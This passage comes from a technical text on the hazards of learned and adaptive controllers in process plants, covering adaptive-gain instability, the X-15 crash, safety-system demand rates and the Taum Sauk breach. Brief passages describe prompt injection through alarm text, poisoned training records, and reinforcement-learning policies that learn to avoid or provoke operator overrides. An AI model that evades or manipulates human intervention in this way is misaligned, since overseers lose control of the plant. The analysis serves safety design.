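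A language model used as a supervisor may treat text in maintenance notes or alarm messages as instructions. Altered training records can have a delayed effect, since they don't change the controller until it is retrained.

Random-noise tests can badly underestimate how much manipulated inputs can change a policy's output. Suppose the output depends equally on n inputs, each slightly wrong. Independent errors partly cancel, and their typical combined effect grows with √n. If an attacker chooses the errors to all push the output the same way, the effect grows with n, so it is larger by a factor of √n. That factor is about 6.4 for the 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman benchmark and about 30 for the 930 sensors that the Kawasaki crude unit's system monitors. It is an upper limit for this simple linear case, because the attacker would have to control every input and know its effect to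 reach it. A nonlinear policy with a steep region can react more strongly.

Fixed limits on the setpoint restrict the damage that any false input can cause. If the reflux loop accepts only setpoints from 18 to 22 tonnes an hour, a false price cannot push it outside that range, although a poor setpoint within the range can still waste energy or spoil product. Removing inputs that add little to performance leaves fewer that can be wrong or manipulated. A safety instrumented system with its own sensors can still protect the plant when the supervisor's data are false, provided that the attacker cannot reach those sensors too.

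### Which checks catch which faults

| Fault | Validity flag | Redundant sensors | Physical balance | Detection of unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed transmitter | Yes, if the flag reaches the controller | Yes | Usually | Often |
| Frozen reading | Only if the system tests for missing variation | Once the process moves | Once the process moves | Once related readings move |
| Clipped reading | If the system flags the end of the range | If another sensor has a wider range | If the excess is large | Poorly, if training included clipped readings |
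| Slow drift | No | Yes, unless the sensors drift together | Once it exceeds the meters' combined error | Late |
| Recalibration or a replaced gauge | No | If the other sensor stayed the same | Sometimes | Often, if the step is large |
| Fault in a shared component | Rarely | No | If the balance uses independent meters | Sometimes |
| Coordinated manipulation | No | Only if one sensor is out of reach | Only if one meter is out of reach | Not if the false data imitate normal operation |
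| Confounded training records | No | No | Rarely | No; test moves are needed |

With two sensors, a controller can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can use the middle value, so readings of 20.0, 20.1 and 23.0 give 20.1. This protection fails if the sensors share a weak point, as the three power signals did in Florida in January 2019.

A physical balance compares measurements that must agree. In steady operation, the feed to a column equals the combined flow of its two products. Suppose the feed is 100 tonnes an hour and the products are 40 and 60, and each meter has a standard error of 1 per cent. The combined standard error is √(1² + 0.4² + 0.6²), or about 1.2 tonnes an hour. An alarm set at twice that value, about 2.5 tonnes an hour, detects a 2.5 per cent fault in the feed meter but misses a fault of up to 6 per cent in the meter on the smaller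 product. The balance also doesn't identify which meter is faulty. No physical balance applies to an electricity price, which the plant can only compare with a plausible range or a second supplier's figure.

Detectors of unfamiliar states check for combinations of readings that the training data did not contain. Suppose steam flow and temperature usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.95. A steam flow 1.5 standard deviations above normal is unremarkable, and so is a temperature 1.5 below. But a standard distance measure that accounts for the correlation puts the combination 9.5 units from normal, compared with 1.5 if both readings were equally far above normal.

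But the correlation in those records comes partly from the legacy controller. In the example at the start of the section, every normal point lies on y = −2u, so a detector trained on the records would reject every test move and almost every action of a better controller. Engineers therefore have to refit the detector after the new controller takes over. If they refit it too often, it comes to treat a slow drift as normal.

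## Controllers that keep learning in service

A controller that keeps learning in service can adapt to a fault, as a detector does when engineers refit it too often. But the controller also acts on what it has learned, so a wrong adjustment changes the plant's behaviour and therefore the data it learns from next. Control engineers met this problem decades before reinforcement learning reached industry. Many of their adaptive controllers had only a few adjustable gains, so their failures are easier to trace than those of a neural network.

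### A gain that adjusts itself

Take a controller with two adjustable gains, kᵣ and k:

u = kᵣ·r − k·y

Here r is the setpoint and y the measurement. The designer specifies the response the plant should give, yₘ, and a rule that changes the gains according to the error e = yₘ − y:

dkᵣ/dt = r·e and dk/dt = −y·e

If the setpoint and the measurement are positive and the measurement is too low, kᵣ rises and k falls. Both changes push the measurement up.

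Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested a rule of this kind on a simulated plant. The designer's model of the plant is 2/(s + 1), which settles at twice its input with a time constant of one second. The desired response is 3/(s + 3), three times as fast, and for the modelled plant the gains kᵣ = 1.5 and k = 1 would achieve it exactly. The real plant has an extra part that the designer left out:

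2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra part leaves the steady value unchanged and delays the response by only about 0.13 seconds. It still changes the stability of the loop. With k held fixed, the behaviour depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

and the loop is stable only if k is below about 17. At that limit it oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians a second. The designer's model is stable at any positive gain, so it gives no warning of the limit.

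Rohrs and colleagues started each simulation from gains that would have been stable if fixed.

| Setpoint | Disturbance in the measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | k drifts until the loop goes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | k drifts until the loop goes unstable |

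At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant's output moves opposite to its input. Raising kᵣ therefore makes the output swing further in the wrong direction, which increases the error and raises kᵣ again. In the first simulation, the loop became unstable while both gains were still within the range that would be stable if they were held fixed, so an alarm set at the fixed-gain limit of 17 would have come too late.

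The drift in the last row has a different cause. With the setpoint at zero, yₘ is zero and e = −y, so the rule becomes dk/dt = y², which is never negative, and k can only rise. If the sensor has a constant offset of 3, the loop reduces the measurement to 3/(1 + 2k) but never to zero. The gain then takes about 800 seconds to climb from 0.65 to 17, and for most of that time the measurement appears to improve. Because the drift rate depends on the square of the disturbance, an offset of 0.3 would take a hundred times as long, about 22 hours, and a one-hour commissioning test would not reveal the drift.

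### Bursting

Quiet operation causes trouble of its own. Suppose a process follows

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·uₜ

with true values a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. An adaptive controller estimates both numbers from recent data and sets its gain to (a − 0.4)/b, so that each deviation shrinks to 40 per cent of its size in one step. With correct estimates the gain is 1.

When the plant sits at its setpoint for a long time, y and u are almost zero and the data contain little information about a or b. Many estimators also discount old data to follow changes in the plant. At a discount of 1 per cent a step, data from a plant test keep less than 1 per cent of their original weight after 500 steps, and the estimates then depend mostly on noise. If the estimate of b drifts down to 0.125, the gain rises to 4. Each deviation then changes sign and grows by 10 per cent a step, so a deviation of 0.01 reaches 1 after about 48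 steps.

The oscillation gives the estimator enough information about the process to correct itself, the plant settles, and the next quiet period begins. Engineers call these episodes bursting. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, constructs a scenario that applies to a wide class of estimators, which suggests that changing the estimator will not remove the problem. Neural networks can burst too. *Preventing bursting in adaptive control using an introspective neural network algorithm* (2014) links bursting to drift in the weights and describes it as especially likely in processes that are unstable without control or that initially respond in the wrong direction.

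*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, a review by Anderson (2005), covers bursting, the counterexample and a subtler failure. A fitted model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change based on the model can make the loop unstable. For example, the model 2/(s + 1) describes the counterexample's plant well at a gain of 1, but an engineer who trusted the model and raised the gain to 20 for a faster response would make the loop unstable.

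### Remedies and what they cost

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. In the example with the constant offset of 3, a dead zone of 0.5 would stop the drift at k = 2.5. A dead zone of 0.05 would be too narrow, because k would pass 17 before the error became small enough. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, and the controller does not correct real errors inside the zone.

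Fixed bounds on the gains also stop the drift. Limiting k to 8 would leave a gain margin of about two. But choosing that limit requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model omits. Even within the bounds, rapid changes between gains that are each safe when held constant can still destabilise a loop.

Designers therefore also limit the speed of adaptation. Slow adaptation helps separate the two processes, but Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe how it can become unstable through a drift that does not occur in loops with fixed parameters.

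Another remedy adds a term that pulls the gains back. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, uses

dk/dt = −γ·(y·e + ν·y²·k)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation and ν the strength of the pull. With a setpoint of zero, k now settles at 1/ν instead of rising for ever. Nguyen stabilised the plant from the counterexample with ν = 0.426, a value calculated from the omitted dynamics. The price is that the plant no longer follows the desired response exactly.

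Test signals can keep the estimator supplied with information, though they reduce product quality, as described earlier. Rohrs and colleagues point out that their destabilising signals would have passed the usual test for sufficient excitation, so test signals need to provide excitation at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. In a commentary printed with their paper, Karl Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, recommends monitoring the excitation. If it is poor, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting, rather than fit a model to bad data.

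### The X-15 accident of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, an X-15, a US rocket plane, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That system changed its own gains by a fixed rule, so it was not a learned controller.

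NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. This kept the gain close to the highest the loop could tolerate, without measuring the air around the aircraft. The method relied on the oscillation to indicate the loop's condition, but during 65 flights it was sometimes misleading. Pilot commands and electrical noise resembled the oscillation and lowered the gain when high gain was needed. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so that the gain kept rising. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available movement of the surfaces that controlled both pitch and roll.

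The timeline of the last flight comes from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 leaves its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor starts an electrical disturbance that lasts nearly three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeds its bank angles; a slow yaw begins |
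| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

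The controller contributed most clearly to the loss of the aircraft in the last 17 seconds, when the system oscillated. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to structural loads from this oscillation. According to NASA, saturation after the spin left the aircraft without damping or effective control, as it had more briefly on the earlier flights. The system's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known.

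Adams's part is less certain. The evidence suggests that he misread an attitude display that had two modes and forgot to disengage the adaptive system when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But his workload was extremely heavy, control was unreliable during the disturbance, and ground controllers repeatedly told him that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. Managers had also allowed the experiment on board without environmental testing. Adaptation therefore did not start the accident, but it probably removed his last chance of survival.

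Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller's limitations a larger role. They simulated the aircraft with an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced the heading drift, the dive and the oscillation. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight. They infer that this controller would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. Barshi and colleagues list no such loss of effectiveness, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

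### From adaptive gains to learned policies

The limit of 17 applies to one simulated plant and does not predict when a neural network will fail. But the conditions behind these failures can recur in online reinforcement learning, where a policy changes during operation, and in periodic retraining on plant data. Updates may respond to disturbances, and data from quiet operation may contain too little information to guide them.

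The learned PID tuner in Ma and Zhang (2025), *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, illustrates the quiet case. A small network with two layers of 64 units chooses the three PID settings. During training, the reward includes a bonus when the error is below 0.05:

bonus = 0.1 / (|e| + 0.05)

The bonus is 1 at the edge of this band and 2 at zero error. Ma and Zhang report better stability and tracking than existing learned tuners, in simulations and drone flights. But if an engineer let the same network keep training in a plant that stays at its setpoint, almost any gains would receive a reward close to 2, including gains that would make the loop unstable after the next disturbance. The reward would therefore do little to stop the gains from drifting.

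Ma and Zhang train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. As with slow adaptation, small changes can still add up to a large one. If each update could raise the probability of an action by 20 per cent, ten updates could raise it sixfold. Ma and Zhang also blend each new action with earlier ones, which smooths the gains without limiting their final values.

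Further training can make a policy worse, even without new plant data. This happened to Shou and colleagues' PID tuner, and only tests on a separate set of processes revealed the decline. A controller that updates itself in a running plant would need an equivalent check before each new version took control.

Restricting what the policy can change makes such checks easier. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) trains a policy to choose recipe values and PID settings for a simulated polymerisation reactor. Its example recipe for filling and emptying a tank has five such values, whereas a policy that acted every minute through an eight-hour batch would make 480 decisions. In the reactor simulation, the method approached the performance of optimal control. An operator can read a feed rate or waiting time before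 the step begins, and engineers could confine updates to the gap between batches. However, a poor value may remain in force for a whole phase of the batch.

### Learning from retuning and overrides

Retuning a control loop changes the process that a learned controller above it acts on. Suppose a learned supervisor measures the effect of each setpoint change after five minutes. The flow loop beneath it has a time constant of two minutes, so the flow has completed 92 per cent of the change by then. An engineer detunes the loop to spare a worn valve, and the time constant rises to ten minutes. The flow now completes only 39 per cent of the change in five minutes, and the supervisor learns to make changes 2.3 times as large. When somebody replaces the valve and restores the old tuning, those changes are far too large. A record of tuning changes would let engineers suspend learning or separate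 the data from the two periods.

Operator interventions can also corrupt the data. If the policy proposes 40 per cent steam and an operator applies 60, the good product that follows is evidence about the 60 per cent setting. If the log stores the proposed action instead of the applied one, the policy learns that 40 per cent was enough.

A policy may learn to avoid being overridden even when the log records the right action. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines this problem by comparing two standard learning algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning. Suppose running a column near a limit gives a reward of 100 if the policy continues and 60 if an operator intervenes, which happens half the time. A more cautious operating point gives 90. Sarsa learns from the action that actually follows, so it values running near the limit at 80 and moves to the cautious point. Q-learning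 values each state by the best action available there, so it still learns a value of 100, and the interventions do not change its preference.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, including continued exploration, and that a modified Sarsa is too. The proof assumes that the learner can eventually form accurate values for every state and action, which a neural network trained on limited plant data may not do. PPO learns from runs as they happened, so interventions can affect it much as they affect ordinary Sarsa.

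Whether a plant's control policy should learn from an override depends on the reason for the override. If it keeps pressure within a limit, engineers may well want the policy to learn to stay away from that limit. But if an operator takes over so that a technician can clean a sensor, the policy should learn nothing from it. The log should therefore record the reason for each intervention.

A policy can also learn to provoke overrides if they reduce its total penalty. Suppose a difficult feed incurs a penalty of 30 units if the policy handles it and 10 if an operator does. If provoking a takeover adds 5, the policy reduces its penalty by 15 by pushing the column towards a limit, even when the operator's 10 units are counted. Handing over may be the right decision here, but provoking an override is a bad way to do it. A designer can give the policy a separate action that requests an operator,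 and penalise reaching the limit heavily.

### Two learners on one plant

When two controllers learn on the same plant, the process each one controls includes the other's current policy. Suppose one adjusts reflux on the column to hold the top purity, and the other adjusts steam to hold the bottom purity. They retrain in turn, and each finds the best setting for the other's current behaviour, but that setting is no longer right once the other retrains.

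In the simplest steady-state case, each full round of retraining multiplies the remaining discrepancy by

κ = g₁₂g₂₁ / (g₁₁g₂₂) = 1 − 1/λ

where λ is the relative gain introduced earlier. At λ = 2.5, κ is 0.6 and the discrepancy nearly disappears after ten rounds. Rosenthal's simulated column has a relative gain of about 36, which gives a κ of 0.97. Halving the discrepancy would then take about 25 rounds, or almost half a year if both learners retrain once a week. If κ exceeds 1, each round makes the discrepancy larger, although each learner has improved its own result against the data it had.

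Training both policies together in a simulator avoids this sequence of outdated responses if the simulator represents the coupling correctly. Separately trained policies may need a step that corrects their combined actions, as the voltage agents of Liu and colleagues did. In a working plant, engineers can also update one policy at a time and let the process settle before collecting data for the next. This shows which update caused a change, but it does not speed up convergence when the relative gain is high.

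### Frozen policies and a changing plant

Freezing the policy before it enters service removes most of these hazards. Its parameters cannot drift or burst, operators cannot accidentally train it, and any other learning controller on the plant does not have to adapt to changes in it. The installation at Yokkaichi keeps its policy fixed between releases.

| Hazard | Continuous learning | Fixed between tested releases | Never updated |
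|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and bursting | Possible at any time | Only if a faulty release passes its tests | None |
| Lessons from overrides | Take effect during operation | Enter through the next training set | None |
| Several learners | All may change at once | Engineers can change one at a time | None |
| Change in the plant | The controller follows it, and may hide it | The error lasts until the next release | The error accumulates |

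The X-15 programme allows an unusual comparison because one aircraft had an adaptive control system and the other two had fixed-gain systems. Pilots rated the two types about equally in most phases of flight, but the adaptive system was better in thin air and early in atmospheric entry, where conditions changed most. Continuous learning may therefore add little in a plant that runs near one operating point and more in one that often changes feed or product. If the changes are predictable, an engineer can instead tabulate gains for each condition in advance.

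Adaptation can also conceal a deteriorating plant. NASA reports that X-15 pilots generally did not notice failures of electronic components in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for them. Similarly, a plant controller that gradually raises its gain to compensate for a fouled heat exchanger keeps the product on target until the valve reaches its limit. With a frozen policy, the same fouling shows up earlier as worse control. Engineers can detect fouling under an adaptive controller by recording its gains or parameters along with the product measurements.

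A frozen policy becomes outdated as the process changes. Suppose the response of a process to its valve strengthens by 2 per cent a month, and the controller starts with a gain margin of two. The loop reaches its stability limit after about 35 months. If retraining restored the original margin, doing it once a year would leave a margin of nearly 1.6 just before each release. Faster change would require more frequent releases, each with the same approval as any other modified controller. A new catalyst can change the process abruptly, so engineers would have to retrain before the restart or run the unit on its fallback controller until a tested version is ready.

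## Operating closer to limits and the load on safety systems

A learned controller can keep a plant stable, avoid every fault described so far and still make an accident more likely. If its task is to increase profit, it will usually move the plant closer to a limit, so the safety instrumented system has to act more often.

### Why profit lies at the limits

Suppose the buyer of the column's top product requires 99 per cent purity and pays nothing extra for 99.5. Higher purity takes more steam, so the most profitable purity is exactly 99 per cent. The most profitable feed rate is also at a limit, because each additional tonne an hour earns money until something, such as the pressure in the column, prevents a further increase.

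When profit keeps rising with a setpoint, the best value of that setpoint is at a limit. Skogestad observed that the most profitable point is often at a limit, and this holds for many plants, whether MPC or a learned policy controls them. There are exceptions, such as the simulated reactor of Bloor and colleagues, where too much heat destroys the product.

Measurements vary, so operators leave a margin between the setpoint and the limit. They often leave more than they need, because a trip makes their shift difficult and a little lost profit does not. An optimiser counts unused margin only as lost profit.

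### How the margin sets the number of demands

A demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act. Suppose the column trips at 10 bar, its pressure setpoint is 9.5 bar, and the pressure varies around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. The margin is then 5 standard deviations. If the variation is Gaussian (the bell curve) and its pattern doesn't change over time, a formula that the engineer Stephen Rice published in the 1940s gives the rate of upward crossings:

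N = N₀ · exp(−m²/2)

Here N₀ is the rate at which the pressure rises through its mean, and m is the margin in standard deviations. If the pressure rises through its mean every 10 minutes, N₀ is 52,560 a year. At m = 5, the trip acts about once every five years. If an optimiser raises the setpoint by 0.1 bar to 9.6 bar, m falls to 4 and the trip acts about 18 times a year, 90 times as often.

### The once-a-year boundary

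The safety standard IEC 61511 treats rare and frequent demands differently. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains that a protective function is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In the example, the boundary is at 4.66 standard deviations, or a setpoint of about 9.53 bar, and the optimiser crosses it without anyone changing the safety system.

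For low-demand functions, engineers usually estimate the accident rate by multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). A simple function with a dangerous failure rate λ and a test every T years has a PFD of about λT/2, because a hidden failure lasts half a test interval on average before the test finds it. Alan King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives the example of a function that fails once in 25 years (λ = 0.04 a year) and is tested yearly, so its PFD is 0.02. At 100 demands a year, the multiplication gives two accidents a year. That is impossible, since an accident requires the function to have failed and it fails only once in 25 years.

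The multiplication goes wrong because it counts every demand during a hidden failure as a separate accident. When demands are frequent, the first one after the failure causes the accident and also reveals the failure. King uses an approximation that allows for this:

H = λ · (1 − exp(−DT/2))

The accident rate, H, is close to D × PFD when demands are rare and levels off at λ as they become frequent. The table shows both calculations for the column, using King's failure rate and test interval and assuming no other protection.

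| Margin (standard deviations) | Setpoint | Demands a year | Accidents a year, D × PFD | Accidents a year, King's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.50 bar | 0.20 | 0.0039 | 0.0037 |
| 4.66 | 9.53 bar | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 4.5 | 9.55 bar | 2.1 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 9.60 bar | 18 | 0.35 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 9.70 bar | 584 | 12 | 0.040 |

Reducing the margin to the limit from 5 standard deviations to 4 raises the accident rate about elevenfold, from once in 270 years to once in 25. The rate rises gradually, with no jump at one demand a year, the boundary between low-demand and high-demand modes. Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction between the modes somewhat arbitrary. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, found that the standard PFD formulas become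 very conservative between the two modes.

Using the low-demand formula at a high demand rate overstates the risk, so it mainly wastes money. King describes an oil and gas project where operators expected about 22 demands a year on a pressure function. The low-demand calculation called for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the second of four grades of reliability, but the correct one required only SIL 1. An optimiser creates the opposite danger of understating the risk, because the engineers sized the safety function for one demand in five years and their calculation stays on file after the demand rate has risen to 18 a year.

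Some of the plant's other protection also loses its value. In high-demand mode, King disregards the layers that act before the safety function, such as an operator's response to an alarm. If operators prevent half of 36 potential demands a year, the other 18 would still expose any failure within weeks.

The hardware may no longer comply either. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, a SIL 2 function must normally tolerate one hardware fault in high-demand mode, but not in low-demand mode. A single pressure sensor that met the standard at 9.5 bar could therefore fail to meet it at 9.6. More frequent testing is a poor substitute. In their flare drum example, meeting the PFD target takes about 4 tests a year at 2 demands a year, but 36 at 20 demands, which they consider unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment. Real demands can count as tests to some extent, but if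 a demand exposes a failed function, the plant has to rely on whatever protection is left.

### Whether better control earns a smaller margin

Better control can allow a higher setpoint by reducing variation. If a learned controller cuts the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.08 bar, the setpoint can rise to 9.6 bar with the margin still at 5 standard deviations. Companies have long justified MPC this way, and the argument is largely sound for ordinary variation. Tighter control may leave quicker swings, which cross the mean more often, but doubling N₀ only doubles the number of demands.

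Engineers measure the standard deviation in normal running, but many demands come from upsets such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling water. Suppose the column has four upsets a year, and the peak rise in pressure follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 bar. The expected number that reach the trip each year is 4 · exp(−margin/0.2), with the margin in bar.

| Standard deviation | Setpoint | Margin | Demands a year from ordinary variation | Demands a year from upsets | Total |
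|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 bar | 9.50 bar | 0.50 bar | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 0.08 bar | 9.60 bar | 0.40 bar | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 bar | 9.75 bar | 0.25 bar | 0.20 | 1.15 | 1.34 |

The margin is 5 standard deviations in every row, but the last row is in high-demand mode. This rule allows a smaller absolute margin as the controller performs better in normal running.

The reply would still hold if the controller reduced upsets in the same proportion as ordinary variation. In the last row, the mean peak would have to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 bar. Faster or better-coordinated action might achieve part of that reduction. But once the cooling valve is fully open, the peak depends on the size of the condenser, regardless of the control rule. A learned policy may also have been trained on few upsets.

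A short trial cannot show how large a margin is needed. With four upsets a year, a one-month trial has a 72 per cent chance of containing none. It would contain about 4,400 upward crossings of the mean. By Rice's formula, the highest excursion that should occur about once in that time is 4.1 standard deviations, so the trial gives little direct evidence about what happens at 5 standard deviations. To choose a margin in bar, engineers need a simulator that reproduces the upsets or the recorded peaks of past upsets.

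Sensor error also reduces the margin. If the pressure sensor reads 0.1 bar low, the controller holds the real pressure at 9.6 bar while the screen shows 9.5. A trip with its own accurate sensor would then act about 18 times a year, while one that shared the faulty sensor would act too late.

### What the reward charges for a trip

A reinforcement learning policy chooses its margin according to what its reward charges for a trip. Suppose each standard deviation of margin given up earns €500,000 a year, and each trip costs C. Moving closer by a small amount raises the number of trips in proportion to m · N, so the policy gains until

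N = 500,000 / (C · m)

| Cost per trip in the reward | Margin the policy settles at | Trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 4.1 standard deviations | 12 |
| €100,000 | 4.65 | 1.1 |
| €1.1 million | 5.2 | 0.09 |

The second row might represent lost production and a restart. But with a PFD of 0.02, each demand also carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident. If an accident would cost €50 million, that adds an expected €1 million per demand, which gives the third row. A production budget leaves out this expected accident cost, even though it makes up most of the true cost of a trip.

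If the reward doesn't penalize trips and the simulator restarts the column immediately, the policy has no reason to keep a margin below the trip point. It raises the feed until the trip cuts it back, then raises it again, so the trip becomes the column's routine high-pressure controller. An override could do this job safely because the trip would still be there as a backup, but here the trip itself has no backup.

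Many simulators would hide this problem because their trips always work. A policy trained in one never encounters a vessel above its pressure limit, so only the penalty for a restart discourages it from reaching the threshold. Training behind a safety filter, which the next section covers, can have a similar effect.

Even a reward that penalises accidents correctly gives a policy little guidance once demands on the safety system are frequent. Cutting demands from 18 a year to 12 lowers the accident rate in King's formula by only about a quarter of a per cent, because almost every hidden failure still meets a demand. A policy that starts with frequent demands therefore has almost no safety incentive to begin reducing them. A fixed minimum margin, enforced outside the reward, avoids this problem. Designers can also penalise crossings of a threshold set inside the trip limit. A threshold at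 3 standard deviations would be crossed about 11 times a week, often enough for training to detect a change that would take years to appear in the count of trips.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir, December 2005

On 14 December 2005, pumps overfilled a mountaintop reservoir at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri. The water poured over the wall and broke through about 200 metres of the dam. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes, and the flood destroyed a house and caught motorists on a nearby road. The main accounts are FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) and *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), by an independent panel that FERC appointed. Both reports describe conventional PLCs and no learned controller.

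The station's owner, AmerenUE, pumped water uphill to a reservoir at night, when power was plentiful, and released it through turbines during the day. The reservoir had no spillway, so only its level controls prevented an overflow. The reservoir wall had settled unevenly, and its lowest panel was about a foot (30 cm) lower than the wall beside the instruments.

| Level | Height relative to the lowest wall panel |
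|---|---|
| Full level before autumn 2004 | 61 cm below |
| Full level from November 2004 | 30 cm below |
| Backup probes, original settings | 30 and 24 cm below |
| Backup probes, as found after the breach | 13 and 21 cm above |
| Reading when the last pump stopped | 100 cm below |
| Estimated true peak | 19 to 25 cm above |

The margin halved in autumn 2004, when AmerenUE lined the reservoir and replaced its instruments. The company says the old level gauge had sunk about a foot along with the wall. The new markings showed true heights, but the plant still used the same number for its full level, so the water stood a foot higher. FERC calculated that the new pressure sensors, even when correctly mounted, could be wrong by 58 per cent of the remaining margin.

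The pumps' normal stopping level now coincided with the lower of two backup probes, which were meant to stop the pumps if the main control failed. Two weeks after the reservoir returned to service, that probe tripped a pump. The plant's staff and a contractor treated such trips as spurious. But because the settings overlapped, some demands on the probe were to be expected in normal operation, as they are when an optimiser moves a setpoint up to a trip level.

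They responded by making the backup less sensitive. In December 2004 the contractor added a 60-second delay, and the plant raised the probes. In February 2005 the contractor changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet before the pumps stopped. If each probe had a 2 per cent chance of failing independently, the backup's chance of failure would have risen from 0.04 per cent to almost 4 per cent. Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why the probes were set at their final height, above the lowest part of the wall, though in an October 2005 email an employee recalled choosing levels so that "normal wave action wouldn't cause nuisance trips".

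Meanwhile, the main sensors hung in plastic pipes that the designers had not bolted to the dam, because bolts would have pierced the new liner. The pipes came loose and bowed, which lifted the sensors and made the water level read low. After waves went over the wall in September 2005, staff added a 12 cm correction. In October they found the bent pipes and lowered the pumps' stopping point by two feet (61 cm), but the repair had to wait for a diver. By 14 December the reading was about four feet (1.2 metres) too low, twice what the October change allowed for.

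Late on 13 December, the level reading stayed flat for about 12 minutes with both pumps running, when it should have risen by about two feet. The control system recorded this but had no alarm for it. At 5:15 the next morning, an operator stopped the last pump by hand when the reading was just below the automatic stopping point. The reservoir was already overflowing. The water had probably reached the lower probe by then, but it may never have reached the upper one.

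Of the changes to the backup, the height of the probes and the rule that both had to be wet were much more damaging than the 60-second delay, which allowed the water to rise only about 2 cm with one pump running. FERC estimates that if either probe could have stopped the pump after ten seconds, the water would have peaked at least 9 cm lower. Water would still have gone over the lowest panels, but little might have gone over the section that failed, because its top was higher, near the level of the lower probe.

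The evidence that profit drove the high water level is mixed. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*, employees told the Associated Press that the company filled the reservoir as high as possible because each foot of water meant profitable generation. The plant's superintendent described pressure from superiors after ordering the lower level in October. The company, however, attributed the foot of margin lost in 2004 to a change of gauge that nobody thought through. The extra foot of water added only about 1.3 per cent to the volume stored.

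The lost margin was still large enough to matter. If the pump had stopped a foot lower that morning, with the same error in the reading, the water would have peaked 5 to 11 cm below the lowest panel. The error was growing, so a lower stopping point might only have postponed the overflow. Hendron and colleagues list the small margin among the primary causes, along with the loose sensors, the misplaced probes, the near-absence of visual checks and the missing spillway.

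A learned optimiser that caused frequent trips would put plant staff under pressure to raise a trip threshold or lengthen a delay. Those changes would also reduce the number of logged demands on the safety system. A falling count is therefore a sign of better control only if the trip's setting, delay and voting logic have stayed the same.

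## Safety gates and fallbacks as a source of failure

Engineers usually place a gate between a learned controller and the plant to keep the controller from triggering the plant's trips. The gate applies a simple, fixed check to every command. If a command fails, the gate changes it or hands the plant to a conventional fallback. This limits the damage a bad policy can do, but it adds more fixed logic between the controller and the plant. The gate may block a good action or pass the early steps of a harmful sequence, and the fallback may no longer suit the plant.

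### A trusted check around an untrusted controller

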